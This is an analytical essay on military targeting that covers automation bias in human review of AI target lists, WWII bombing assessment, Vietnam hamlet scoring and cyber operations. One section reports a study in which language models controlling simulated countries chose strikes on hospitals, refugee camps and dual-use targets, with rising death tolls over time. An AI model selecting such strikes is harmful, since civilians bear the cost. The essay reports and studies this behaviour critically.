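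People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. They think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because many participants had little reason to trust their first one. On average, they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin.

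The 2026 study separated good changes from bad ones. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds in which participants received AI advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
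| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, which is encouraging, but the reason is less clear. The cadets were volunteers, were better at the task, and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Once Kahn and colleagues adjusted for these differences, neither knowledge of AI nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who would make the error. They acknowledge that they cannot show that military training caused the difference.

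Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training". This adviser was right no more often than the untested one, so the cadets were trusting a label, though Kahn and colleagues take the result as a sign of well-judged trust. In a headquarters, trusting the label is useful only if the people who supply it have tested the software honestly.

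The last row of the table probably exaggerates people's distrust of AI. The AI was right in about half the trials, so a figure of 45 per cent of all trials would mean that people ignored roughly nine tenths of its correct advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four ninths of them, would produce about 1,560 trials before any exclusions, and the study reports 1,592. The count therefore seems to include people who were already right, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The same flaw would make the cadets' advantage look smaller than it was, because members of the public started with fewer right answers to abandon.

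### How reviewing a target list differs

Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so the experiments measured how often advice makes people abandon a view they already hold. A reviewer sees the software's answer first and may never form a separate view.

Human review works well when the reviewer can see the evidence needed to check the program's judgment. Wood and Rebera give the example of a program that flags someone as a threat, after which a guard looks at the video and sees that the person is unarmed. But a photograph does not show whether a man belongs to an armed group, and a barracks may look much like a school in an image.

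Advice that is wrong half the time gives people good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Targeting software that is right nine times out of ten may therefore be harder to supervise than the adviser in the experiment. The cadets also had no commander who wanted more targets by morning. The experiments left out errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system never drew their attention to it.

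### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known report of hurried approval concerns Israel's Lavender program. Longreads (2024) quotes Abraham's investigation, in which an intelligence source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source usually spent about "20 seconds" checking that each target was male before authorising a bombing. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had chosen someone. The sources' explanation, as Fortune summarises it, was that the list was very long and most of the people on it mattered little. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts.

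Checking a target's sex catches only the women flagged by mistake. Lavender's reported accuracy of 90 per cent implies that it wrongly flagged 3,700 people, and every man among them would pass this check.

In its public account, the IDF calls reports of AI selecting targets autonomously "completely false". It says its rules leave identification and approval to people and require an individual assessment of the civilian harm expected from each strike. The sources quoted by Longreads made a different claim, that people approved every name but hardly looked. The IDF's account describes what its procedures require but gives no figure for the time analysts spend, so it may be accurate about the rules even if practice fell far short of them.

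Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", but they don't offer another figure. They cite a Washington Post investigation and believe that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. The 20-second figure comes from one source describing their own practice and is not a measured average. Nobody outside the Israeli military can say how typical it was.

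RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that, if reviews were that short, the reasons were a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers and fatigue. GZERO Media quotes a simpler explanation, that the military "did some tests and decided they were confident with the margin of error". On that account, an officer who passed a name in 20 seconds was following policy, and the people most responsible for the wrong names were those who had accepted the error rate. Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend training and practical guidance to help people assess a program's output critically. That should help with automation bias, but it will do little where superiors have already decided how much error to tolerate.

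American officers face a similar difficulty. They supposedly review every target in Iran, Klare reports, but Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House fears that people will rely on the system too much to double-check it. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An article from the National Defense University describes how people keep the authority to decide but gradually become supervisors with less and less time to reflect. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the assumption that such systems merely assist, and argue that software that identifies and nominates targets can push people out of decisions the law expects them to make.

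### Language models that choose targets

When reviewers add less to a list, more depends on what the software proposes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three publicly available language models in 90 simulated air wars, 30 per model. In each war, one model controlled all six imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds of strike were on military targets, five were on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five were on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

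| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A simulation had room for 252 actions. Countries that filled every slot at random would have made about 42 strikes on civilian targets, so all three models largely avoided them. When the models did choose such a strike, the failure was different from the one at Minab, where the file misidentified the building, because the menu correctly labeled targets such as hospitals.

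The models also chose strikes with higher estimated death tolls as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each type of dual-use or civilian strike a rough death toll based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A short test before deployment could therefore miss behaviour that appears later in a war.

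These rates do not predict how a military system would behave. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and newer models have since replaced all three. But LLaMA chose nearly four times as many civilian targets as Gemini under the same conditions, so a ministry that changes its supplier may also change how often its planners receive an unlawful proposal. Reviewers should catch a proposal to bomb a hospital, but they would have more trouble with bridges and power plants, which may be lawful targets depending on the military gain and the harm to civilians. Every model chose at least five targets of this kind for each plainly civilian one.

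Drinkall did not test people on the same scenarios, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better. There is little historical reason to expect that they would, since by Drinkall's measure every Bomber Command raid that carried out the British directive of February 1942 would have counted as a breach.

### Harris and the "panaceas"

People who chose targets by hand were often stubborn, and Arthur Harris is the standard example. He dismissed any plan to cripple Germany by hitting one kind of target as a "panacea", including the plans to bomb ball bearings and oil. He was right about bearings but wrong about oil. Portal, his superior, spent much of the winter of 1944–45 urging him by letter to put more effort into oil. Harris offered to resign, and Portal kept him. In his 1947 memoir, *Bomber Offensive*, Harris conceded that the attack on oil had succeeded but insisted that the planners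 had been lucky.

He judged both plans by the same prejudice, although comparing German stocks and substitutes would have shown how the plans differed. Others also found it hard to give up a choice they had defended. Zuckerman and Rostow were still arguing for theirs long after the war.

People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, who had the final say, rejected the identification under extreme stress.

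Task & Purpose reports that Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. The Israeli military says its tools reduce errors by giving analysts more of the relevant intelligence. Both claims are plausible, though the Israeli account includes no measurements.

This history shows that human target selection was not good. Human authorship still had some value, because Harris put his prejudice in writing and signed it, so Portal knew whose view he had to change and the reasons behind it. Portal still failed to change it, which shows that being able to question a reason doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the answer.

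### Failures of people, software and both together

People are more likely than software to cling to a position they have defended, and to give the last file of a shift less attention than the first. A program has no reputation to protect, although the company that sells it and the unit that runs it do. But people are better at noticing when nobody has asked an important question. Software can also repeat one mistake across thousands of entries, while a careless analyst's mistakes affect only the files he handles.

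Some failures require both a machine error and a person who trusts the machine too much. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the automated identification of aircraft and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. More cautious crews might have caught the errors, and relying on the automatic settings would have done no harm if the software had identified the aircraft correctly.

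Improving the software can make the combined result worse. Suppose a program gets 10 of every 100 entries wrong and wary reviewers catch six of the errors, so four survive. A better version gets only five wrong, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only one error in ten, so an average of 4.5 survive. These numbers are invented, but Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests the effect could be real. If developers also use approved entries as training examples, each mistake that a hurried reviewer passes trains the program to make more like it.

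A guest commentary published by RUSI proposes moving human judgement to a point where people have full information and no time pressure. This suits decisions about which categories count as targets and how much error to accept, which shape a list far more than any single approval does. Early judgement cannot replace a later check, because a building's use may change after planning ends.

A headquarters could easily test whether its later check catches errors by carefully examining a random sample of the proposed entries. If 10 per cent of the sample is wrong, good reviewers should be rejecting roughly one entry in ten. If they reject only one in a thousand, they are adding little. The rejected entries would also be worth keeping, because Gospel lacked such examples in 2021.

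## Finding out whether the attacks worked

A headquarters can find out how accurate its target list is by carefully checking a sample of the entries, but not whether attacking the targets helped. After the raids on Schweinfurt, a photograph could show that bombs had wrecked the bearing plants. To find out how the damage affected the German army, an analyst also needed to know how many bearings Germany had in stock, which machines could run without them, and how many tanks Germany would have built without the raids, which no one could observe.

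Even physical damage was hard to judge. Analysts worked from photographs taken at high altitude while the Germans tried to mislead them, and Air & Space Forces Association's *The Question of What to Target* (2010) calls damage assessment "as much an art as a science". Analysts did learn to measure accuracy. In early 1942 less than a quarter of Bomber Command's bombs landed within three miles of the target, and by the end of the war 95 per cent did. But experts have never agreed on the bombing's effect. A historian who worked through German railway records thought that cutting off coal deliveries did most to defeat Germany. An official historian of British intelligence, who had studied intercepted signals, chose oil, and Haywood Hansell, who had helped to plan the American campaign, chose electricity.

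### The Butt Report

On 24 December 1940 the RAF photographed two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen, in the Ruhr. It estimated that 296 aircraft had attacked them with 262 tons of high explosive, but the photographs showed no major damage to either plant. Doubts about what crews were hitting grew over the next few months. In the summer of 1941 Lord Cherwell arranged for David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, to check the crews' claims.

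Butt examined 633 photographs that bombers had taken at night in June and July, and compared the place each one showed with the target. Nearly half were not taken at the moment of bombing, but he could still compare them with the navigator's calculated position. He reported on 18 August that, of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The share was two in three over French ports and one in ten over the Ruhr. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen with no moon. A third of the aircraft sent out had not claimed an attack, so only about two in nine of the whole force got within five miles. A circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 75 square miles, and many of the crews inside it must have bombed open country.

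Bomber Command objected. Its senior staff officer, Robert Saundby, pointed out that the weather had been bad and the photographs covered only a tenth of the sorties. He also suggested that squadron commanders gave cameras to the crews they trusted least, which would make the results look worse than they were. Arthur Harris later said the opposite, that cameras went to the best crews. The bias Saundby suggested would have to be enormous for the claims about the Ruhr to be accurate.

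Butt had measured whether crews reached their targets, but Britain still had to decide how to respond. It could have cut back the bomber force or waited for better navigation aids. The Air Staff started work on navigation, but it also looked for targets too large to miss. Charles Portal had written in February that mass attacks on industrial areas were the next best policy if the attack on oil failed. Butt's figures ruled out the main alternative, bombing railway yards around the Ruhr on moonlit nights.

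In September the Air Ministry worked out what attacking whole towns would require. Its model was the German raid on Coventry, which had dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. By the planners' index, activity in the city fell by 63 per cent and took 35 days to recover. The planners thought these figures were in proportion to those for other bombed British towns, and supposed that six such raids in succession would put a town "beyond all hope of recovery". Their calculation ran as follows:

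1. The 43 chosen German towns had 15 million people. One ton for every 800 of them came to 18,750 tons a month.
2. Only a quarter of the aircraft would attack the right town, so the force had to take off with 75,000 tons.
3. At three tons per aircraft, that meant 25,000 sorties a month. A squadron of 16 could fly 100, so Britain needed 250 squadrons, or 4,000 bombers.

If every crew had found its town, 1,000 bombers would have been enough. Bad navigation quadrupled the number the Air Staff asked for.

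Portal told Churchill that this force could break Germany in six months. Churchill replied that it was "very disputable" whether bombing alone would be decisive, and pointed out that perfect accuracy would help as much as quadrupling the force. Portal answered that Britain had already planned its production around the bomber offensive, and that if Churchill had lost faith in it, he would need a new strategy. Churchill had no alternative to offer and kept the policy, but he warned that Germany's war industry might carry on even if most of its towns became uninhabitable.

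### How the bombing surveys reasoned

The Allies made a much larger attempt to measure results at the end of the war. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey had posts for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Its staff inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas. The historian and US Army officer Gian Gentile describes their method in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (2001). Field teams wrote a standard report on each bombed site, and analysts in London used the reports to estimate the effect on an industry and then on the whole war economy.

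For the larger estimates, they had to work out what Germany would have produced without the bombing. They began with German production plans, but the chairman's office warned them not to treat the gap between planned and actual output as the loss from bombing, because a factory can also miss its target when the plan was unrealistic or the steel never arrived.

Small differences in such reasoning produce very different answers. Ehlers, in *Bombers, 'Butchers,' and Britain's Bête Noire*, a defence of Bomber Command's record, writes that Germany built 31 per cent fewer aircraft than it would have without the bombing, and that it could have built 55,000 more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because Germany accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, and a 31 per cent reduction would mean a loss of about 18,000. The 55,000 figure is closer to the total Germany would have built that year without the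 bombing.

The British survey team avoided some of this guesswork by comparing output in bombed and spared towns, but this could not show how the output was used. By Ehlers' figures, anti-aircraft guns rose from 14 per cent of German war production in early 1940 to 29 per cent in early 1943. A gun built to defend Essen counts as war production as much as one sent to Russia, so comparing output misses this effect of the bombing.

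Both the numbers and the gaps in them made interrogation important. American analysts questioned Albert Speer for six days in May 1945, and George Ball, one of the Survey's directors, compared it to finding the page of answers after months on a puzzle. Speer and other prisoners had reasons to distort the truth. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* notes that many wanted a scapegoat, usually Hitler or Göring, and that some probably hoped for better treatment, though interrogators could check their statements against other evidence. The division that studied morale counted expressions of low morale in captured letters. According to Gentile, its staff also gave civilians sedatives to make them talk, and asked for one that would dissolve in cocktails.

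### Who chose the questions

Gentile mainly objects that the American airmen decided in advance what the Survey would ask. They wanted evidence to support an independent air force after the war. Orvil Anderson, a general who helped run the Survey, told colleagues to "know what you are looking for, then seek to confirm it". In 1944 the Enemy Objectives Unit, the American economists in London, raised the wider question of whether the country had been right to put so much of its resources into air power, but advised treating it as secondary. The colonel who designed the Survey confined it to the effects of bombing.

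In a hostile review of Gentile's *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, published under the same title, Meilinger (2001) finds the charge that the Survey was biased unproven. Meilinger, a retired air force officer, doubts that anyone could have pushed men such as Ball and John Kenneth Galbraith into distorting their findings. He also notes that the Survey's chairman, Franklin D'Olier, denied any interference, and that Gentile does not contest the findings.

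The record of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey supports Meilinger's view of its conclusions, since an organisation set on flattering the air force is unlikely to have reported that the Schweinfurt raids had no measurable effect on war production. But Gentile is right that its questions were narrow. The Survey could tell the air force which targets had been worth bombing, and nobody asked whether the same men and materials would have done more in the army or navy. Its study of morale had a somewhat broader stated aim than he suggests, which was to examine civilians' attitudes, behaviour and health, but it was still chiefly interested in their "willingness and capacity" to support the war effort.

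Britain's survey had a more obvious conflict of interest. Solly Zuckerman, who had designed the plan to bomb French railways, became its scientific director, and Zuckerman Archive's *British Bombing Survey Unit* lists transport among the main subjects the survey had to assess. Churchill allowed only a modest inquiry, according to Ehlers, and the report remained unpublished until the 1990s. Senior RAF officers did see the report, though, and argued about it. Zuckerman Archive's *Comments on the BBSU overall report* describes a critique by one of them, Ralph Cochrane, on which Zuckerman wrote his own views.

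### Scoring hamlets in Vietnam

In South Vietnam the United States used a computer to help choose where to bomb, and it kept enough data for economists to find out decades later what the bombs had done. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes both the system and the bombing's effects. From 1967, American advisers gave each hamlet a security grade under the Hamlet Evaluation System. The first grades were personal impressions, which often proved wrong, so a consulting firm designed a formula. Advisers and local officials then answered 169 questions about guerrillas, politics and the economy, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure).

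The program began by treating all five grades as equally likely, then adjusted the odds after each answer. Suppose guerrillas have entered a hamlet, and that they enter 5 per cent of A hamlets, 10 per cent of Bs, 20 per cent of Cs, 40 per cent of Ds and 80 per cent of Es (invented numbers). Dividing each percentage by their sum, 155, gives a 52 per cent chance that the hamlet is an E and a 3 per cent chance that it is an A. On a scale from 5 points for an A to 1 for an E, the weighted average is 1.84, which the program would round to 2, or D. It calculated 19 such scores on different subjects, rounded each one, and combined them by fixed rules into the overall grade.

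The real percentages came from a survey of field officers. Their answers varied widely, so the designers threw out the extremes and averaged the rest. The grades that planners received, such as B or C, did not show this uncertainty. Planners used them, along with troop positions and other information, to allocate the week's planned air strikes. Before 1968 a planner had to answer a detailed set of questions for each sortie, but the military shortened this process as the number of sorties grew.

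### Two hamlets on either side of a line

Planners sent bombers to places where they expected guerrillas, so the fact that more heavily bombed hamlets had more guerrillas is weak evidence of what the bombing did. To isolate its effect, researchers need to compare hamlets that were alike in everything except how much they were bombed.

Because the scores were rounded, two almost identical hamlets could receive different grades. A score of 4.4999 became a 4, and a score of 4.5001 became a 5. Dell and Querubin recalculated the unrounded scores and compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery fire near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in the hamlets just below, against an average of 28 per cent.

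Several checks suggest that bombing caused the later differences. The two groups had been similar before they received their grades. Local officials could not manipulate which side of a line a hamlet fell on, because nobody saw the unrounded scores. Ground troops and naval forces did not treat the two groups differently in the following quarter. The most convincing check comes from 1969, when the computer produced grades in a trial but nobody sent them to planners. That year, falling below a line did not affect how much a hamlet was bombed. If some hidden feature of low-scoring hamlets had led to the bombing in other years, it should have done so in 1969 too.

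The table shows the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount. The average amount meant fire near homes in about a quarter of the months until the Americans withdrew. "Viet Cong" was the American name for the communist insurgents.

| Outcome | Average | Change due to bombing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political branch is active | 25% | +25 |
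| Viet Cong attack officials, local forces or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 |

Bombing produced more insurgents and a weaker government, the opposite of its purpose. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Falling below a threshold raised long-run exposure to bombing by only 4.4 points, so the estimates scale up a small difference about sixfold. The 95 per cent range for the effect on guerrilla squads is roughly 5 to 49 points.

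The advisers who supplied the hamlet data might have exaggerated the danger to justify the bombing, but separate opinion surveys and military records support the finding. It applies only to hamlets bombed because of a marginal grade, not to strikes that planners would have ordered anyway because they had good intelligence on the target. Bombardment does not always strengthen insurgents. A study of Chechnya that Dell and Querubin cite found fewer insurgent attacks from villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random.

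The grades also created a loop in which bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and brought more bombing. The computer measured security reasonably well, but the people using the grades read a falling grade only as a reason to bomb, when it was also evidence that the last bombs had failed. Sorties flown and tons dropped, the air force's favourite measures of progress, rose with each round of bombing.

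The military's own tapes held the information needed to tell whether the attacks worked. Robert Komer, who directed the agency that collected it, wrote in 1970 that its full use "may have to be left to the academic community". The tapes survived only because a court case against IBM required copies.

### Feedback in targeting software

Modern software could create the same loop. It could also create one that the hamlet grades did not, in which developers judge a program against its own mistakes. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and hurried reviewers reject only ten of the wrong ones. Developers then treat the 990 approved targets as correct examples. A new version that proposes exactly those 990 will score 100 per cent in their tests, although 90 of them are wrong, and adding more data approved in the same way will not reveal the error.

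Completed strikes may not be useful examples. In Vietnam the count of enemy dead mixed civilians with insurgents, so a strike that killed the wrong person could still be recorded as a success. The developers need labels from people who investigated what was at the site without knowing what the program proposed. They also need to examine some of the entries that nobody attacked, because strike records contain no information about the targets the program missed.

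Faster damage assessment can let planners revise target lists sooner. The Vietnamese hamlets received new grades every quarter, while Maven can reportedly review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. That speed is useful if a missile launcher has survived. But it may take months to learn how a factory's customers adapt or whether a dead man's brothers join an armed group, so a list revised the same afternoon can only account for physical damage.

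The best-known public figures for today's systems, such as 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, are like counts of sorties and tonnage. They measure how much a military has done, not how the strikes affected the enemy.

Software makes one kind of evaluation easier, because any program that gives scores and applies a cut-off creates pairs like the Vietnamese hamlets, with nearly equal scores but different treatment. A military could compare what happened afterwards in areas just above and just below the cut-off without ordering extra strikes. This test would also avoid the problem with the figures from Somalia, where the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the software. The military would have to keep the exact scores, including those of places it did not attack, and collect the results from a source other than the program. Officers would also have to leave the cut-off alone,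 because the cases on either side would no longer be alike if they moved it to include a particular target.

This method works for many small, similar decisions, such as which of several thousand villages to strike. It is much less useful for an economy, because bombing one factory also cuts output at the spared factories that depend on it. A planner who wants to know whether bombing 1,450 industrial targets weakened Iran also has only one case to study.

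## Choosing targets in cyber operations

After 1945, people accepted that bombers could destroy a large set of targets but argued about whether the destruction had helped. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), points out that cyber operations have not even been shown to cause such destruction. A cyber operation exploits weaknesses in computer systems, or in the way people use them, to harm the systems' owner. The old arguments about morale and production apply only to operations that disrupt or damage a system, not to espionage, which only steals information.

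### Rattray's comparison with bombing

In his book *Strategic Warfare in Cyberspace* (2001), Gregory Rattray, a US Air Force officer who commanded an information operations squadron, compared strategic bombing with what people then called information warfare. Enthusiasts for both promised a quick victory by bypassing the front line and striking the enemy's rear. Bombing had taken nearly 50 years to reach its full potential, and Rattray implied that information warfare might take as long.

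In *Information warfare*, a 2002 review of the book, Berkowitz warned that advocates of information warfare might be claiming far more than it could do, as early advocates of bombing had done with aircraft. Information warfare had failed during NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, according to the Pentagon's analysis, and official reports called the attempts to shape Serbian perceptions "amateurish". Berkowitz expected digital attacks to be most useful in support of ordinary forces.

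The economic school of wartime bombing adapted to cyber operations more easily than the morale school. Power, banking, transport and communications all run on computers, so planners could again look for a few targets on which an economy depends. Hardly any cyber strategists have taken up the morale school's ideas. According to an article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, there is no meaningful advocacy of using cyberattacks to break an enemy's will. The belief that civilians would panic survived mostly among people worried about defending against such attacks.

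### Damage that an enemy can repair

In 2011 Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, told the US Senate that the next Pearl Harbor "could very well be a cyber attack". In response, Gartzke (2013), in *The Myth of Cyberwar*, imagines that the Japanese aircraft of 1941 had carried "delay bombs", which disabled ships for hours, days or perhaps weeks but did no lasting harm. He argues that such a raid would have been worthwhile only as the start of an invasion of the American mainland, which Japan could not have carried out.

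Gartzke thinks most cyber damage is temporary. Engineers can get a power grid or an airport running again fairly quickly. Giving in would not recover what the victims have already lost, so the loss gives them little reason to change their policy. The attack is useful if troops or aircraft exploit the interval before repairs are complete, so it can aid conventional force but is a poor substitute for it.

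A government that threatens to shut down a telephone network also has to show that it can, and the demonstration helps the owner find and repair the flaw that the attack relies on. Gartzke calls such weapons "use and lose" capabilities. By contrast, when other countries learned in the 1990s that the United States had stealth aircraft, the knowledge did not help them much to shoot the aircraft down. Gartzke adds that attackers who hide their identity have trouble making demands, because the target does not know whom to surrender to.

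The contrast with bombing is less sharp than Gartzke suggests, because bombed factories such as Schweinfurt's also recovered. The larger difference is that repairing a network usually removes the flaw that let the attackers in, so they have to find another, whereas bombers could return to a rebuilt oil plant in the same place.

### Access as a selector of targets

A bomber crew needed to know where a factory was and to survive the flight, whereas a cyber operator needs a way into the computers that run the factory. The operator cannot attack the factory if there is no way in or if it does not depend on computers. Maschmeyer writes that attackers can produce only the kinds of effect for which a suitable system exists.

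Access also limited the bombers, as when the Americans could not reach the aircraft engine plants around Berlin. But range and weather affected all the factories in a district alike, and planners could measure range on a map. Access to computer networks differs from one network to the next. Operators may work for months before learning whether they can get in, and they may lose access when the owner installs an update. This tempts them to attack whatever they have managed to enter and work out afterwards why it was important.

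Industries with many plants are especially difficult targets. As with ball bearings, losing half of an industry may do limited harm, while losing nine tenths would be catastrophic. If an industry has ten plants and attackers have an independent 50 per cent chance of getting into each, they will get into five on average, but into nine or more only about 1 per cent of the time. If automated searching raised the chance for each plant to 90 per cent, they would get into at least nine 74 per cent of the time.

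Automated searching could therefore be very useful to someone who has already chosen the right industry, but it is little help in choosing one. An operator whose list of reachable systems grows from 50 to 5,000 has many more places to get in. To find out which of them matter, the operator would still have to know who relies on each system and how they would manage without it. The Committee of Operations Analysts struggled with the same question in 1943, even though it knew where the factories were.

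### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer compares hacking to planting a spy in an enemy's factory. Both depend on secretly turning the enemy's own system against him, and both force the attacker to trade off three things:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect.
- Intensity combines how badly the attack harms each target and how many targets it affects.
- Control is the attacker's hold over the system and over what happens once the attack begins.

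Learning how someone else's system works takes time, and attackers who hurry make mistakes. Those who go deeper into a system, or into more systems, are more likely to be noticed. Discovery usually ends the operation because the victim can remove the intruder's software and fix the weakness that let it in. Attackers who gain speed, reach or control therefore tend to lose some of the other two.

A patient attacker can sometimes hit a chosen factory. Stuxnet, a computer virus that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the closest thing in cyber conflict to a successful precision raid. It took about five years to develop, yet it still spread well beyond the plant, apparently by accident. A security firm in Belarus discovered it in June 2010.

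### Ukraine's power grid and NotPetya

Maschmeyer tested this theory on five disruptive operations against Ukraine, which he attributes to hackers sponsored by Russia.

| Operation | Preparation | Extent | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | One agency's computers | Restored from backups within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people | Power restored by hand within 6 hours |
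| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | One substation near Kyiv | Power restored by hand within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and victims in 65 countries | Data permanently lost |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | Encryption was reversible |

In the first grid attack, on 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power supplied by three regional companies in western Ukraine. Staff switched to manual control and restored it the same day. The lost electricity was 0.015 per cent of Ukraine's daily consumption, or about 13 seconds' worth. The attackers were lucky to achieve even that, because all three companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier but had not acted on it.

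A year later the same group, known as Sandworm, cut off a substation near Kyiv shortly before midnight. The grid company had learned from 2015 and responded faster. The security firm Dragos judged that the new software could in theory have damaged equipment and caused outages lasting a few days. But that part of the attack failed because the attackers had misunderstood how the equipment communicated.

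Maschmeyer considers the second attack less intense in practice than the first. It was shorter, but the substation lost about 203 megawatts. Over 75 minutes that is up to 250 megawatt-hours, more than was lost in the first attack. This is roughly a minute of national consumption at the average use he cites, and both losses were trivial for the country as a whole.

The Ukrainian cases are evidence about whether attackers can keep the power off with code. Twice they could not, because the companies still had old equipment that people could work by hand. A company that had scrapped its manual switches, or dismissed the staff who knew how to use them, would probably have taken longer to recover. An outage of six hours cannot settle the broader question of whether the American plan of 1941 to bomb Germany's power stations would have stopped its industry.

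NotPetya did far more economic damage. On 27 June 2017 Sandworm activated malware that destroyed the data on infected computers. The malware had reached its first victims through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. A great many Ukrainian firms used the program, and its supplier had neglected at least one server since 2013. Access seems to have influenced the choice of target at least as much as any theory of the economy. The supplier was also a kind of bottleneck, but figures for industrial output would not have revealed this, and no wartime analyst ranking industries by their importance to the war would have put accounting software near the top.

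Maschmeyer puts the cost at about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's national output for 2017, a little under two days' worth. His source is a Ukrainian news report of 8 July, eleven days after the attack, so the figure must have been a forecast. He does not compare infected firms with spared ones, as the British survey team did for German towns. The damage was real, but its size is uncertain. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective*, argues that cyber catastrophes generally do less damage than natural ones.

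The attackers also lost control of NotPetya. Security researchers concluded that the attackers had underestimated how far it would spread, and its victims included Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The United States imposed sanctions and later indicted six Russian military intelligence officers, while Ukraine continued to move towards the European Union. Sandworm spent twice as long on BadRabbit as on NotPetya and limited how the software spread. BadRabbit hit few targets, and 65 per cent of the victims were in Russia.

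These five cases fit the theory but give it only modest support. One scholar graded all five on scales he designed. Sandworm carried out four of them, and the 31 months counted for the second grid attack include the 19 months it spent on the first. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's low opinion of cyber operations ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that such operations can be used in many settings but become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Wartime goals are usually both important and urgent.

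Some of the slowness may come from how armed forces organise themselves. An article in War on the Rocks reports that US Cyber Command, the American military headquarters for cyber operations, takes weeks or months over operations that could contribute to a crisis within hours. The article attributes the delay to the command's inheritance from the National Security Agency, an intelligence service that values patience. If this is right, commanders could choose to move faster, but by Maschmeyer's reasoning they would give up some control or intensity.

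### How the public reacts

Some predictions of what a cyberattack would do to civilians recall the fears of the 1930s. Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, opens with a writer's warning of "chaos in our streets" once banks, transport and utilities crashed. Lawson compared such scenarios with historical evidence, including wartime bombing, which had not caused the expected mass panic. In a 2013 article with the same main title, he called it unrealistic to expect failing infrastructure to bring down a whole society, and traced the idea to an older fear of technology out of control.

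The bombing evidence on this point is strong, since people in Hull and Hamburg kept working after they lost their homes. However, a hidden attacker might frighten people differently from a bomber overhead, so researchers have studied reactions to cyberattacks directly.

*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which 2,028 people watched television news reports of attacks on vital infrastructure in the United States, Britain and Israel. Some reports showed cyberattacks and others showed conventional terrorism. Of the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for military retaliation. Anger explained the link between the attacks and support for retaliation better than anxiety or a sense of threat did.

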